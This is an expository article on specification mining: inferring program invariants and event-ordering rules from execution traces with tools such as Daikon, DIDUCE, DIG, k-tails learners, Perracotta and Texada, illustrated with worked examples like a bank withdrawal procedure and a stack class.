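# Specification mining and invariant inference from observed program behavior

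## What can be learned about a program by watching it run?

Specification mining means working out what a program does from records of its runs. A tool runs the program on many inputs, records what happens and looks for regularities, such as a number that never went below zero or a file that the program always closed after use. It offers these regularities as a specification, a precise statement of what a program or component does or should do. A specification may cover only part of the behavior. For programming interfaces alone (APIs, the sets of functions through which one piece of software uses another), *Automated API Property Inference Techniques*, by Robillard, Bodden and colleagues, surveys more than 60 techniques from 2000 to 2010.

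### Specifications and traces

A specification for a single procedure is often a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition must hold when a caller invokes the procedure, and the procedure guarantees the postcondition when it finishes. *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs* (2019) gives the example of `push(item)` on a stack, whose postcondition is that `item` is on top.

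An invariant is a property that holds every time execution reaches a given program point. A program point is a place in the code where a tool records values, such as the entry or exit of a procedure. So a precondition that all callers respect is an invariant at the entry, and a postcondition is an invariant at the exit.

An execution trace records the values or events from one run of a program. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) describes what a trace contains. If a procedure has two parameters and access to three global variables, and it runs twelve times, the trace holds twelve rows of five values recorded on entry to the procedure. A property that is true in every row of every trace is a likely invariant, though a later call may still violate it.

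Programmers often don't write formal specifications, and Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that existing ones quickly go out of date. Library documentation often describes each method separately and omits how the methods must work together, as Krka, Brun and Medvidovic point out in *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2026) mention old industrial systems whose owners have lost even the source code, leaving only executable files.

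A program without specifications is harder to change or verify. Ernst and colleagues set out to modify an undocumented 563-line C program. The invariants they inferred from its runs helped them understand it, and they found an unreported array-bounds error in the process. The effect on verification is more direct, because a verifier checks a caller using only the specification of the procedure it calls, not that procedure's body. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that returns the largest element of an array. If its specification guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element, the verifier cannot prove to a caller's benefit that the result came from the array, even though it always does.

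### Observed, actual and intended behavior

It is easy to confuse what a program did in the recorded runs, everything it can do, and what its programmers meant it to do. A small banking procedure illustrates the differences.

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    return balance − amount
```

The code contains no check. Every test calls it with an amount no larger than the balance, and suppose also that the largest amount in the tests is 500. A tool that watches the tests could report all three of these properties:

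| Property | True of the recorded runs? | True of the program? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result equals balance − amount | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every withdrawal the bank allows |
| The result is never negative | Yes | No | Yes |
| The amount is never above 500 | Yes | No | No |

All three rows fit the traces equally well. Reading the code distinguishes the top row from the other two, since a call with balance 50 and amount 80 returns −30 and nothing prevents a call with amount 600. But telling the middle row from the bottom one requires knowing something that isn't in the code, namely that the bank forbids overdrafts and has no limit of 500.

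`withdraw` may instead have been written on the assumption that every caller checks the amount first. Then "amount ≤ balance" is a precondition, "the result is never negative" follows from it by arithmetic, and any overdraft is the fault of a caller that skipped the check. The traces are identical under either interpretation, so we can't tell from them where the bug is.

Liu and colleagues note that the behaviors the tests exercise are a subset of those the code can exhibit, because the code produced them. Neither set is guaranteed to contain the intended behaviors or to be contained in them, and Liu and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that a long-lived industrial system is correct. Barr and colleagues describe a stricter criterion from the software-testing researcher Elaine Weyuker, by which a set of tests is adequate if the program one would infer from it is equivalent to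 both the actual program and its specification. If `withdraw` was supposed to refuse overdrafts itself, no set of tests can be adequate, because the actual program differs from its specification and no inferred program can be equivalent to both.

Intent is also the hardest of the three to determine. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one programmer's code returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another's drops every copy of the repeated number and returns 1, 3, 4. Runs of either program would yield a clean and consistent specification. Only the person who made the request can tell which one is right, and Lahiri regards this as the central bottleneck in judging any specification, however it was produced.

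### Running the code and reading the code

An invariant is a claim about every time execution reaches a given point in the program. One run can refute it, as the withdrawal of 80 from a balance of 50 does, but a million runs with smaller amounts cannot prove it, because the next run may be the exception. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Edsger Dijkstra's maxim of that name, notes that the maxim does not apply to a procedure with finitely many possible inputs, since one can try them all. This is rarely practical. If `withdraw` takes two 32-bit integers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs to try, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion calls a second.

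Static analysis instead reasons from the code without running it, and in its standard form it covers all possible runs at once. An analyzer can establish that the result of `withdraw` can be negative without a test that happens to show it, because nothing in the code relates the two inputs. Ernst explains in *Static and dynamic analysis* that this coverage makes the results less precise. A program can be in far too many states for an analyzer to track each one, so the analyzer uses a simplified model and must make weaker statements to remain correct. For a function that returns the absolute value of its argument, it may establish only that the result is not negative, or merely that the result is a number.

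Dynamic analysis examines actual runs, so it doesn't need a simplified model of the program. The recorded values are exact, and some questions that are difficult for static analysis become trivial. For example, it is notoriously hard to tell from the code whether two pointers refer to the same memory location, but Ernst notes that at run time this takes only a one-cycle comparison.

The weakness of dynamic analysis is that its results depend on the test inputs. Ernst and colleagues ran a program that sums an array on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Their tool found that the result was the sum of the elements, but it also found that the length was between 7 and 13, which was true only because of how they had generated the arrays. Nearly all such incidental properties disappeared when they used another 100 arrays with a different distribution of lengths and values. The researchers knew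 how these inputs had been generated, but Ernst concedes that with an inherited test suite, it can be hard to tell a property of the program from a property of the tests.

Static and dynamic analysis differ less than they seem to, and Ernst himself argues that they mirror each other. Both examine only some of the possible runs directly. Some static analyses consider only paths that go through each loop once or not at all. In 2003 he called for hybrids, and several now exist. *AutoFraming* (2026) lists DySy and SymInfer, which combine recorded runs with symbolic execution (running the code on symbols that stand for arbitrary values). But neither reading the code nor running it supplies the missing knowledge about overdrafts.

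### The assumption behind the mining

*Mining Specifications*, the 2002 paper by Ammons, Bodík and Larus that gave the field its name, argues that traces can reveal something about what a program *should* do. Their project page, *Specification Mining*, summarizes the reason as "Common behavior is correct behavior." A program in use has presumably passed some tests, so most of what it does is right, and a tool that identifies the common behavior will usually have identified the correct behavior.

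One example is a server program that opens a network connection and should close it at the end. One rarely taken branch returns early and leaves the connection open. Reading the code doesn't reveal which path is the mistake. In the traces, nearly every run closes the connection, so a miner can learn the rule and a verifier can then use it to find the bad branch. The `withdraw` procedure is similar. Its code doesn't guarantee that the result is never negative, but the bank wanted that property, and it holds in the traces because the tests used the procedure sensibly.

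The assumption fails when mistakes are common in the traces. Ammons and colleagues saw this in an experiment on 17 programs for the X11 windowing system. They wanted the miner to learn a copy-and-paste rule: a program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim. Five of the programs violated the rule, and the miner did not find it when trained on all the traces together. It found the rule only after an expert removed the traces that broke it, which requires already knowing roughly what correct behavior looks like.

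It also fails, less visibly, when a behavior is common but doesn't matter. In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su describe a Java program that sets a file's archive attribute and then its symbolic-link attribute. A miner may report that order as a rule, but when Gabel and Su swapped the two calls, the tests still passed. They propose that a mined specification is true only if the program needs it in order to be correct, which is a much stricter test than frequency. Robillard and colleagues similarly use "pattern" for a common way to use an interface and "rule" for a required one.

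The assumption that a program behaves correctly is weak when the code is new and nobody has checked it. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) says that inference from a program's behavior works best where people trust the implementation. For code from a language model, which may well contain bugs, it recommends starting from the natural-language requirements. Lahiri describes developers who accept such code with little or no review. A specification mined from that code's traces would describe what the code does, even where the code is wrong.

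### Measures of accuracy

Precision is the share of reported properties that are right, and recall is the share of wanted properties that the tool reported. Both depend on who decides what is right and wanted. If a tool reports only the three properties in the table, its precision is 33 percent judged against the code, where one property is right, and 67 percent judged against the bank's intentions, where two are. If the bank also wanted every withdrawal to be logged and to trigger a message to the customer, the tool has found two of four wanted properties, so its recall against the bank's intentions is 50 percent.

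A false positive is an inferred property that held in the observed runs but is not true of the program in general. A false alarm is a reported violation of a specification that turns out not to be a bug. Either can occur without the other. "The amount is never above 500" is a false positive, and a monitor that enforces it will raise a false alarm at the first withdrawal of 600. "The result is never negative" is also a false positive, but a monitor that enforces it catches a real overdraft. A sensible rule can also raise false alarms. Of the five X11 programs that broke the timestamp rule, two had bugs. The other three violations were false alarms, because those programs used the selection mechanism for a communication protocol of their own, where the rule didn't apply.

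High precision is easy to achieve with weak properties, since "the result is a number" is hardly ever wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore call a specification as a whole sound if it admits every behavior that the program can produce, and complete if it admits no others. The array specification that requires only that the result be no smaller than any element is sound but incomplete, because it would admit the answer 100 for the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. Both terms describe fit to the code, not to anyone's intent. Barr and colleagues use the same words nearly the other way round for a test oracle (a procedure that tells correct behavior from incorrect). They call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behavior, and complete if it accepts all correct behavior.

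### Values and order

Specification mining produces two kinds of constraints, which *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (2020) calls value constraints and ordering constraints. A value constraint relates the data at a program point. For example, the result equals balance − amount at the exit of `withdraw`. Daikon, a tool that grew out of work by Ernst and colleagues, infers value constraints. An ordering constraint restricts the sequence of events in a run. For example, a program must open an account before withdrawing from it and must not withdraw after closing it. Ammons and colleagues mined ordering constraints and summarized them as state machines. They considered the two kinds complementary but expected each to need its own kind of learning algorithm.

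## How does Daikon find invariants in recorded values?

Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as x ≤ y, where x and y stand for variables. It generates candidate invariants by filling the templates with every combination of the program's variables, and discards any candidate that a recorded value contradicts. After checking all the traces, it filters out coincidental and redundant candidates and reports the rest as likely invariants.

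### Recording the values

Before the program runs, a tool called an instrumenter adds code that records the value of every variable in scope at each procedure's entry and exit. These variables include the parameters, the global variables and, at an exit, the return value. The instrumenter can also add this code at the head of a loop. At an exit, Daikon also has the values from the start of the call, written orig(x) for a variable x, so it can relate what a procedure returned to what it received.

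Three tests of the `withdraw` procedure might leave this trace:

| balance | amount | result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 250 | 50 | 200 |

The original version of Daikon, which Ernst and colleagues describe, handles only numbers and sequences of numbers, so the instrumenter translates everything else into these forms. For instance, an array of tree nodes becomes two parallel arrays, one of left children and one of right children. In C, a pointer doesn't indicate whether it refers to one value or a whole array, or how much of the array the program has filled. The instrumenter therefore searches the code for places that use the pointer as an array, and during the run it tracks the smallest and largest positions used so far.

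### Templates and derived variables

These are the main templates:

| What fills the template | Examples |
|---|---|
| One number | x = a; x is one of a few values; a ≤ x ≤ b; x ≠ 0; x leaves remainder a when divided by b |
| Two numbers | y = ax + b; x < y; x ≤ y; x ≠ y; y is the absolute value of x |
| Three numbers | z = ax + by + c; z is the product, the minimum or the greatest common divisor of x and y |
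| One sequence | The elements are in sorted order; every element is at least a |
| Two sequences | One is the reverse of the other, or a part of it |
| A number and a sequence | x is an element of s |

Here a, b and c are constants that Daikon works out from the trace. The designers chose templates that seemed natural and widely useful, and they revised the list only between experiments to avoid tuning it to particular programs. By 2007 Daikon checked for 75 kinds of invariant, according to *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007). Daikon's current manual lists the remainder templates as disabled by default, perhaps because they can produce coincidental results. In an early experiment, Daikon reported that a certain variable never left a remainder of 5 when divided by 13, which was an accident of the tests.

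Programmers often care about quantities that have no variable of their own, such as the length of an array. Daikon therefore adds derived variables, which are expressions that it treats like any other variable even if they appear nowhere in the code. From an array s it derives the length, the sum, the smallest and largest elements, and the first two and last two elements. From an array and a whole number i it derives s[i], s[i−1] and the part of the array up to position i. The 2007 version has 25 kinds of derived variable. These let the templates express many more properties. For example, Daikon has no template for "i is a valid position in s", but once size(s) is a variable, the template x < y produces i < size(s).

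Daikon adds derived variables in stages and uses the invariants it has already found to avoid creating useless ones. For example, if j always equals size(s), then s[j] is just past the end of the array, so Daikon doesn't create it. Daikon also stops after a fixed number of rounds, because it could otherwise derive variables from derived variables forever.

Daikon can find only invariants that its templates and derived variables can express, no matter how many tests are run. The 2001 version, for example, could not find a linear relation among four variables because it had no template for one.

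### Testing the candidates

In the `withdraw` trace, the candidate "result > amount" holds in the top row, where 70 is greater than 30, but fails in the next, where 0 is not greater than 500. Daikon then drops it and never checks it again. The same row eliminates "result ≠ 0" and "amount < balance", but not "amount ≤ balance".

If a template contains constants, Daikon uses the early rows to find them. The candidate

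result = a · balance + b · amount + c

has three unknowns, so three independent rows are enough to solve for them. The rows above give a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, which is the line of code in `withdraw`. Checking each later row then takes only a little arithmetic and a comparison.

Nearly all candidates are false, and most fail quickly. In *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues counted the candidates for several programs, including `replace`, the undocumented 563-line C program in which Daikon's output led to the discovery of the array-bounds error. The traces contradicted about 537,300 of some 540,700 candidates. Another 1,749 might easily have been coincidences, and 446 followed from other results. Daikon reported the remaining 1,247. A program for avoiding aircraft collisions had only 136 lines of code but produced almost 5.5 million candidates and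 3,008 reported invariants.

### Filtering out coincidences

Suppose that x ranges from −100 to 99 and is never 0 in the trace. This may be because the program needs it to be nonzero, or it may be luck. Daikon estimates how likely luck is by assuming that x takes each of its r possible values equally often. The chance that a single value is not 0 is then 1 − 1/r, and the chance that none of s values is 0 is

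(1 − 1/r)^s

Here r is 200. With 100 samples the formula gives about 0.61, so a trace without a 0 is not unusual. With 1,000 samples it gives about 0.007. Daikon reports x ≠ 0 only if this value is below a limit that the user sets. At a limit of 0.01, which Ernst and colleagues used in their 2001 experiments, Daikon needs at least 919 samples, none of them 0, to report x ≠ 0.

Daikon decides whether to report a bound by looking at how the values are distributed near it. It reports a maximum if the values just below it are about as common as expected and then stop abruptly, or if the maximum itself is much more common than expected, which suggests that something cut off the larger values. For example, Daikon might report "the amount is never above 500" if many of the tests withdrew exactly 500, but probably not if only one did and the other amounts were small and scattered.

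The number 0.007 is the chance of seeing no 0 if x were random and evenly spread, and the values in a program are usually neither. It does not mean that x ≠ 0 has a 99.3 percent chance of being true of the program. If a tester tries 1,000 withdrawal amounts between 1 and 199 but never thinks to try 0, Daikon will report that the amount is never 0. Trying 10,000 more amounts in the same way makes the number extremely small, but a customer can still enter 0. Ernst and colleagues also say in their 2000 paper that the tests may not represent the way people use the program, and that only the rough size of the number means much.

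A limit of 0.01 is also much too high when there are many candidates. Suppose that a million unrelated variables behave like x, each with a 1 percent chance of never being 0 by luck. Daikon will then report about 10,000 meaningless properties. With a limit of one in a million, and enough samples to reach it, the expected number falls to about one. Ernst and colleagues chose 0.01 partly to show what spurious results look like, and they recommend a much lower limit in practice.

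The number of samples can also mislead. If a loop runs ten times without changing an array, Daikon records the same array at the loop head each time. If it counts each visit as new evidence, a coincidence soon looks like a real invariant. Later versions count a value only if the program has assigned the variable since the last visit.

### Redundant and irrelevant results

Many of the remaining candidates are true but redundant. For example, x = 5 already implies that x is odd and that x ≥ 5. Daikon removes such candidates with a set of specific rules, because a general theorem prover would be too slow. Redundant candidates that no rule covers stay in the output. In `withdraw`, "the result is never negative" and "amount ≤ balance" are equivalent given that the result equals balance − amount, so Daikon reports both unless it has a rule for that case.

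Other results are true but compare unrelated variables. In `replace`, Daikon reported that a true-or-false flag was always less than the first character of a piece of text, which is correct because computers store both as numbers. In their 2000 paper, Ernst and colleagues used a static analysis tool called Lackwit to find which variables can exchange values or appear in the same expression, and let Daikon compare only those. For `replace`, this cut the number of reported relations between two variables by about 97 percent. The researchers themselves judged the removed relations irrelevant to most programming tasks.

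### The cost

Daikon processes each program point separately, so doubling the number of program points roughly doubles the running time. The time also grows roughly in proportion to the size of the test suite, because more tests produce more rows and Daikon checks every surviving candidate against every row.

The number of variables in scope affects Daikon's running time most. An average program point in `replace` had 6 variables of its own and 65 derived ones. These 71 variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, and in principle the number of candidates grows with the cube of the number of variables. But false candidates take little time to check, because most of them fail within a few rows. Ernst and colleagues conclude from their measurements that the time grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. The line they fitted is less steep, with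 five times as many variables taking about eight times as long, where a square law would predict 25 times.

An early version of Daikon was slow. On a 450-megahertz computer, it took 220 seconds to process an average program point in `replace` with 1,000 tests and 540 seconds with 3,000, and it ran out of memory on larger test suites. By 2007, Daikon avoided 99 percent of the checks by skipping redundant candidate invariants. For instance, if two variables are always equal, it tests candidates for only one of them. Researchers have applied Daikon to air-traffic control software with more than a million lines of code, but users often have to restrict it to part of the code or to fewer kinds of invariant on programs that large.

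More tests also bring diminishing returns. For `replace`, the reported invariants changed most between 500 and 1,000 tests, and many of the later changes were only in bounds. One variable, a position in an array of 100 elements, ranged from 0 to 92 with 1,000 tests and from 0 to 99 with 3,000. Only the wider range covers every position in the array. The kind of test matters too. When Ernst and colleagues generated random inputs for `replace`, few contained a valid search pattern, so the functions that process patterns hardly ever ran and Daikon could learn little about them.

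### The array-sum program

Ernst and colleagues first tried Daikon on programs from *The Science of Programming*, a textbook by David Gries that derives each program from a formal specification. They could therefore compare Daikon's results with the book. Daikon found every formally stated precondition, postcondition and loop invariant in the two chapters they tried.

One of these is the program that they ran on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. It steps through an array B of N elements with a counter I and keeps the running total in a variable S. The elements were random numbers from −100 to 100. The results included these:

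| Result | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| At the exit, S is the sum of B | The textbook's postcondition |
| At the loop head, S is the sum of the first I elements, and I is between 0 and N | The textbook's loop invariant |
| N is the length of B | A condition missing from the textbook |
| The program does not change N or B | A fact about the code that the textbook does not state |
| N is between 7 and 13 | The tests |
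| Every element of B is at least −100 | The tests |
| N never equals the last element of B | Coincidence |

The textbook requires only that N is not negative. If N were larger than the length of B, the program would read past the end of the array, and if N were smaller, the program would leave some elements out. Daikon therefore exposed an omission in the textbook when it found the condition "N is the length of B". But it found the condition only because the researchers had written the tests with the textbook author's purpose in mind. Someone could use the same code to add up just the first part of an array, and then the condition would be false.

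The results that reflect the tests are still useful for improving the test suite, because they show which lengths and values the tests have not covered. The claim that N is between 7 and 13 also implies the textbook's precondition that N is not negative. On the second set of arrays, which had a different distribution, Daikon reported N ≥ 0 directly.

The chance test was erratic on so few arrays. Daikon reported the lower bound of −100 at the entry and exit but not the upper bound of 100, although the researchers had generated the elements symmetrically. With another 100 arrays of the same kind, it reported both. It had reported both at the loop head from the start, because the same 100 arrays produced about 1,100 samples there. Counting each array repeatedly may also explain why the coincidence in the last row of the table passed the test. The chance that N never equals the last element in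 100 runs is about 0.61, far above the limit, but it is only about 0.004 if one treats the 1,100 visits as independent.

### The StackAr class

In object-oriented languages such as Java, a class defines a kind of object, with data fields and methods (procedures that work on those fields). An object invariant is a property of the fields that holds whenever a public method starts or finishes, though a method may break it while running. Daikon finds object invariants by pooling the values recorded at the entries and exits of all public methods.

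The example in the 2007 paper is StackAr, a stack with a fixed maximum size. It stores its items in an array called `theArray`, and `topOfStack` holds the position of the most recent item, or −1 if the stack is empty. Daikon's results include these object invariants:

- `topOfStack` is at least −1 and at most the length of the array minus 1.
- No array element up to `topOfStack` is null (Java's marker for "no object").
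- Every array element after `topOfStack` is null.

The bounds on `topOfStack` show that the variable marks the last filled position in the array, not the next free one, which is easy to get wrong when changing the code. The third invariant shows that the method for removing an item also clears its place in the array, which is good practice because Java can then reclaim the memory. But the stored items are never null only because no test put null on the stack, which StackAr allows. As with `withdraw`, only reading the code or running a verifier on it can show whether an invariant holds in general or just in the tests.

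Daikon also finds conditional properties. For the method `isFull`, it reports that the method returns true exactly when `topOfStack` is the last position in the array. A plain template can't express this, because `topOfStack` has different values in different calls. Daikon therefore divides the trace using built-in conditions, such as whether a method returned true or false. `topOfStack` always equals the array's length minus 1 in the calls that returned true, and is always smaller in the rest.

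### Changing an undocumented program

The `replace` program was a more realistic test of Daikon than textbook programs and small classes, which are easy to understand without it. Its 21 procedures copy text from input to output and replace every part that matches a pattern. An asterisk in a pattern means "zero or more repetitions", and the task was to add a plus sign that means "one or more". Ernst and colleagues ran `replace` on 100 of its 5,542 tests, chosen at random, and gave Daikon's output to two programmers, who then made the change together without further help.

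The programmers began by reading the code and searching it for the asterisk. They decided to write the new procedure as a modified copy of `stclose`, which handles the asterisk. They thought the loop in `stclose` ran on every call, which would be true if the variable `lastj` was always less than `*j`. Daikon reported only that `lastj` was less than or equal to `*j`. The programmers then searched the trace for calls in which the two were equal. In several of these calls, `*j` was 101 or more, although it was a position in an array of 100 elements. The program was writing long patterns past the end of the array without warning, and none of the 5,542 tests had led anyone to notice.

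Daikon reported a weaker relation than the programmers expected, but didn't identify it as an error. The programmers noticed the discrepancy because they had an idea of how the code should work. The trace included both faulty and correct runs, and a user with no expectations could have accepted "less than or equal to" as normal behavior.

The invariants helped in other ways too:

- Two parameters of a procedure called `makepat` had the same values in every call, so the programmers could ignore the cases that never arose.
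- They expected another variable, `lj`, always to be less than `j` in `makepat`, but Daikon reported no such relation. The trace contained cases where `j` was 1 and `lj` was 100, and this kept them from building on a wrong assumption.
- Two procedures had been called equally often. This meant that one branch of the code had never run, so the 100 tests were missing a case.
- After the change, most invariants in the rest of the program were the same as before, which suggested that the programmers had not broken anything.

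Ernst and colleagues concede that careful reading, further static analysis and a debugger could have revealed everything that the programmers learned from Daikon. One of the researchers studied the code and worked out how the program stores its patterns. The researchers argue that the invariants summarize a mass of data that nobody would read in full, and that a list of them draws attention to facts that a programmer wouldn't think to check. The array-bounds error supports this. But the study had only one team and one task, and no other team made the same change without Daikon, so it can't show whether the invariants saved time overall. The programmers also had to search through dozens of invariants at each program point, and only some were useful.

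### DIDUCE and DIG

Daikon is still in use. Its list of publications includes a 2025 paper on generating test oracles for web interfaces, which comes with a modified version of the tool.

*Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) presents DIDUCE, a tool that looks for errors while a Java program runs. It starts from the strictest possible assumption, that an expression will always have the value it had the first time. When a different value appears, DIDUCE relaxes the assumption just enough to allow it. In training mode it does this silently, and in checking mode it also prints a warning. A programmer can train it on successful runs and then look at the warnings from a failing run. For a program that crashes after many hours, the early hours can serve as training.

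To keep this fast, DIDUCE stores only two whole numbers for each expression: its first value and a record of which binary digits have never changed. Suppose the amounts passed to `withdraw` have already varied in each of their nine lowest binary digits, which cover the numbers from 0 to 511. A withdrawal of 505 causes no warning, even if that amount is new. A withdrawal of 600 needs a tenth digit, so DIDUCE prints a warning and then accepts any amount up to 1,023.

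DIDUCE's method is much cruder than Daikon's templates. By default it tracks only single values, the change in a value when the program overwrites it, and the types of objects, so it could not infer that the amount never exceeds the balance. Cruder invariants are enough for debugging, though, because a false positive only gives the programmer one unnecessary warning, and DIDUCE ranks its warnings so that the largest departures from earlier behavior are easy to find. Hangal and Lam used it to trace errors in four large Java programs. One was a timing error in a released library for secure network connections, which they estimate would have taken an experienced programmer days to find.

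DIG instead looks for more complicated relations than Daikon can express. Nguyen, Kapur and colleagues, in *DIG*, designed it to find polynomial equations and inequalities of any degree, as well as nested relations among arrays. A program that divides by repeated subtraction shows why this is useful. To divide x = 17 by y = 5, it starts with a quotient q of 0 and a remainder r of 17, and then repeatedly adds 1 to q and subtracts 5 from r:

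| q | r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 |

Daikon's template for linear relations fits this run exactly with r = 17 − 5q, but that equation fails in a run that divides other numbers. The relation x = q · y + r holds in every run and explains why the method works, but none of the templates above can express it, because it involves four variables and multiplies two of them.

If one treats the product q · y as a single variable, the equation becomes linear, and ordinary algebra can solve for its coefficients as it did for `withdraw`. But nobody knows in advance which products matter. Four variables give 15 possible terms up to degree 2 and 35 up to degree 3, each with an unknown coefficient. If a trace has fewer independent rows than there are terms, some equation will always fit it exactly, even if that equation has nothing to do with the program.

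## How are rules about the order of events learned from logs?

A rule such as "close every file that you open" involves several program points, so Daikon can't find it in the values recorded at one of them. To find such a rule, a tool records events, usually procedure calls, in order. Some tools then learn a finite automaton that describes whole runs. This is a model with finitely many states and labeled transitions that accepts some event sequences and rejects others. Other tools test short rules about a few events at a time. The learning is passive if the tool has only a fixed set of logs and can't try inputs of its own.

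### Merging states

Suppose that a program for reading files has produced three logs:

- open, close
- open, read, close
- open, read, read, close

A state-merging tool first arranges the logs in a tree. All three begin with `open`, so they share a branch until they differ. Each point in the tree is a state, and the tree accepts exactly these three logs.

The tool then merges states that appear to be equivalent. In the k-tails method, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972, two states are equivalent if the same sequences of up to k events can follow them. With k = 1, only the next event matters:

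| State | Events so far | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | open |
| B | open | read, close |
| C | open, read | read, close |
| D | open, read, read | close |
| Three end states | One complete log each | None |

The tool merges B with C and merges the three end states. The `read` that led from B to C in the tree now loops from the merged state back to itself, so the automaton accepts `open`, then any number of reads, then `close`. State D stays separate because no log has a third read, but this doesn't affect which sequences the automaton accepts. It would accept a log with a thousand reads, although none of the original logs has more than two.

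The value of k determines how much the tool generalizes. With k = 0, all states merge into one, and the automaton accepts the events in any order. With k = 2, B and C stay separate, because two more reads can follow `open` but not `open, read`. The automaton then accepts only the original logs, though adding a log with three reads would produce the loop.

### When the loop is a mistake

Now suppose that a login program locks an account after three wrong passwords. It has produced four logs:

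- right
- wrong, right
- wrong, wrong, right
- wrong, wrong, wrong, lock

With k = 1, the states before the first, second and third attempts are equivalent, because either a right or a wrong password can follow each of them. The tool merges them into one state, and a wrong password loops back to it. The resulting automaton accepts a right password after a hundred wrong ones and a lock after only one, because the merged state doesn't record how many wrong passwords came before.

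The tool keeps the three states apart only if k is at least 3, but someone who doesn't know the limit can't know which k to choose. A larger k also means the tool needs longer logs to find loops. With k = 3, it would need logs with as many as four reads to find the loop in the file example.

In both examples, an event repeats up to some maximum number of times. That maximum is a rule for the passwords but an accident of the tests for the files, and the logs alone aren't enough to tell which is which.

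### From program logs to an automaton

Logs from real programs mix calls that have nothing to do with each other. Ammons and colleagues give the example of a program that allocates n blocks of memory and then frees them all. No finite automaton can describe these runs for every n, because it would have to count the blocks. But the calls that involve any single block are always one allocation followed by one release, which is easy to learn. Ammons and colleagues therefore extract short sequences of related calls before they learn anything. Their method has six steps:

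1. **Record the calls.** The tool replaces each function of the interface with a version that also logs its arguments and its result.
2. **Link related calls.** If one call returns connection number 7 and a later call uses connection 7, the later call depends on the earlier one. An expert must first list which arguments and results can create, change or use an object.
3. **Extract scenarios.** The user chooses a type of call to study, such as accepting a connection. For each such call in the log, the tool collects up to N calls on which it depends and up to N calls that depend on it, along with any that link them.
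4. **Standardize the scenarios.** The tool replaces values such as 7 and 8 with general names and drops arguments that don't link calls. It also puts calls into a standard order where their order doesn't matter. Two scenarios that do the same thing with different connections then look identical.
5. **Learn an automaton.** The tool uses a variant of k-tails that merges two states if they are likely to produce the same short sequences. It also records how often the scenarios use each transition.
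6. **Remove rare transitions.** These may reflect bugs or irrelevant calls at the edges of a scenario.

In the last step, the tool calculates how likely a run is to use each transition, because raw counts are unreliable here. A transition at the start of a run might occur 5 times in the logs while a loop in the middle occurs 10,000 times, yet every run has to pass through the start.

As described earlier, the tool could not learn the X11 timestamp rule from all the programs together, because some of them broke it. Ammons and colleagues then added the programs one at a time. They learned an automaton from one program, checked the next program's log against it, and had an expert examine the log if it didn't fit. The expert either added the log to the training set or rejected it. These are the results for the 15 programs after the first:

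| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| The log fit the automaton | 4 |
| The log was correct, but the automaton was too narrow | 6 |
| The program had a bug | 2 |
| The program broke the rule harmlessly | 3 |

The expert still had to examine most of the logs. But five of the six logs for which the automaton was too narrow were among the first six added after the initial one, so the method might save more work with more programs. The final automaton had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the rule in the X11 manual. It also showed that programs commonly request ownership of the selected text repeatedly until a check confirms that they have it.

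There were too few logs to remove rare transitions automatically, so the expert decided which of the 27 states to keep. The expert's decisions differed from the tool's calculations on five states.

### Rules about two events

*Towards Better Quality Specification Miners* (Lo and Khoo, 2006) cites the need to remove faulty traces as a limitation of this approach. *Perracotta* (Yang, Evans and colleagues) presents a tool that tolerates some faults by looking for much simpler rules. Like Daikon, the tool fills in templates, but with events instead of variables.

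Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common notation for rules about order. It adds a few terms about time to ordinary logic, mainly "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Here are two examples:

- Always, if the program acquires a lock, it eventually releases it.
- The program does not withdraw money until it has opened the account.

Perracotta's main template is stricter than the lock rule above. It requires two events, P and S, to alternate, as in P S P S. The log "acquire, release, acquire, release" fits the template if P is `acquire` and S is `release`, but not the other way round. The tool tests every pair of event types in a single pass through the log by keeping a table with a small automaton for each pair. With 100 event types, the table holds 10,000 automata, and each new event updates only the roughly 200 that involve it.

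To handle faulty traces, Perracotta divides the log into blocks, each with one or more P's followed by one or more S's. A rule's score is the share of blocks with exactly one P and one S. Suppose a program acquires and releases a lock correctly nine times, then acquires it twice before releasing it. Nine of the ten blocks are correct, so the score is 0.9. The user sets the minimum score a rule needs to be reported. If this threshold is too high, the tool misses real rules that the program sometimes breaks, and if it is too low, the tool reports many false rules.

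A low score doesn't necessarily mean the program is faulty. If a program acquires locks A and B and then releases B and A, the log reads "acquire, acquire, release, release". This looks like a violation unless the log also records which lock each event involves. If it does, Perracotta can examine each lock separately.

Yang and colleagues found 56 interesting rules for the Windows kernel, including many that a Microsoft verification tool already checked. They found a previously unknown bug in Windows by using another verifier to check the rules. Claire Le Goues and Westley Weimer later studied how often mined rules of this kind are false positives.

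### Texada and Synoptic

Texada, which Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh published in 2015, accepts any LTL formula as a template. The user might write "always, if x happens, then y does not happen until z has happened", and Texada looks for events that can replace x, y and z. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the first specification miners to let users write their own templates. Custom templates make Texada more flexible than Perracotta, but the user has to guess the form of the rule. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of placeholders. With 100 types of event, a template with two placeholders has 10,000 possible fillings, and one with three has a million.

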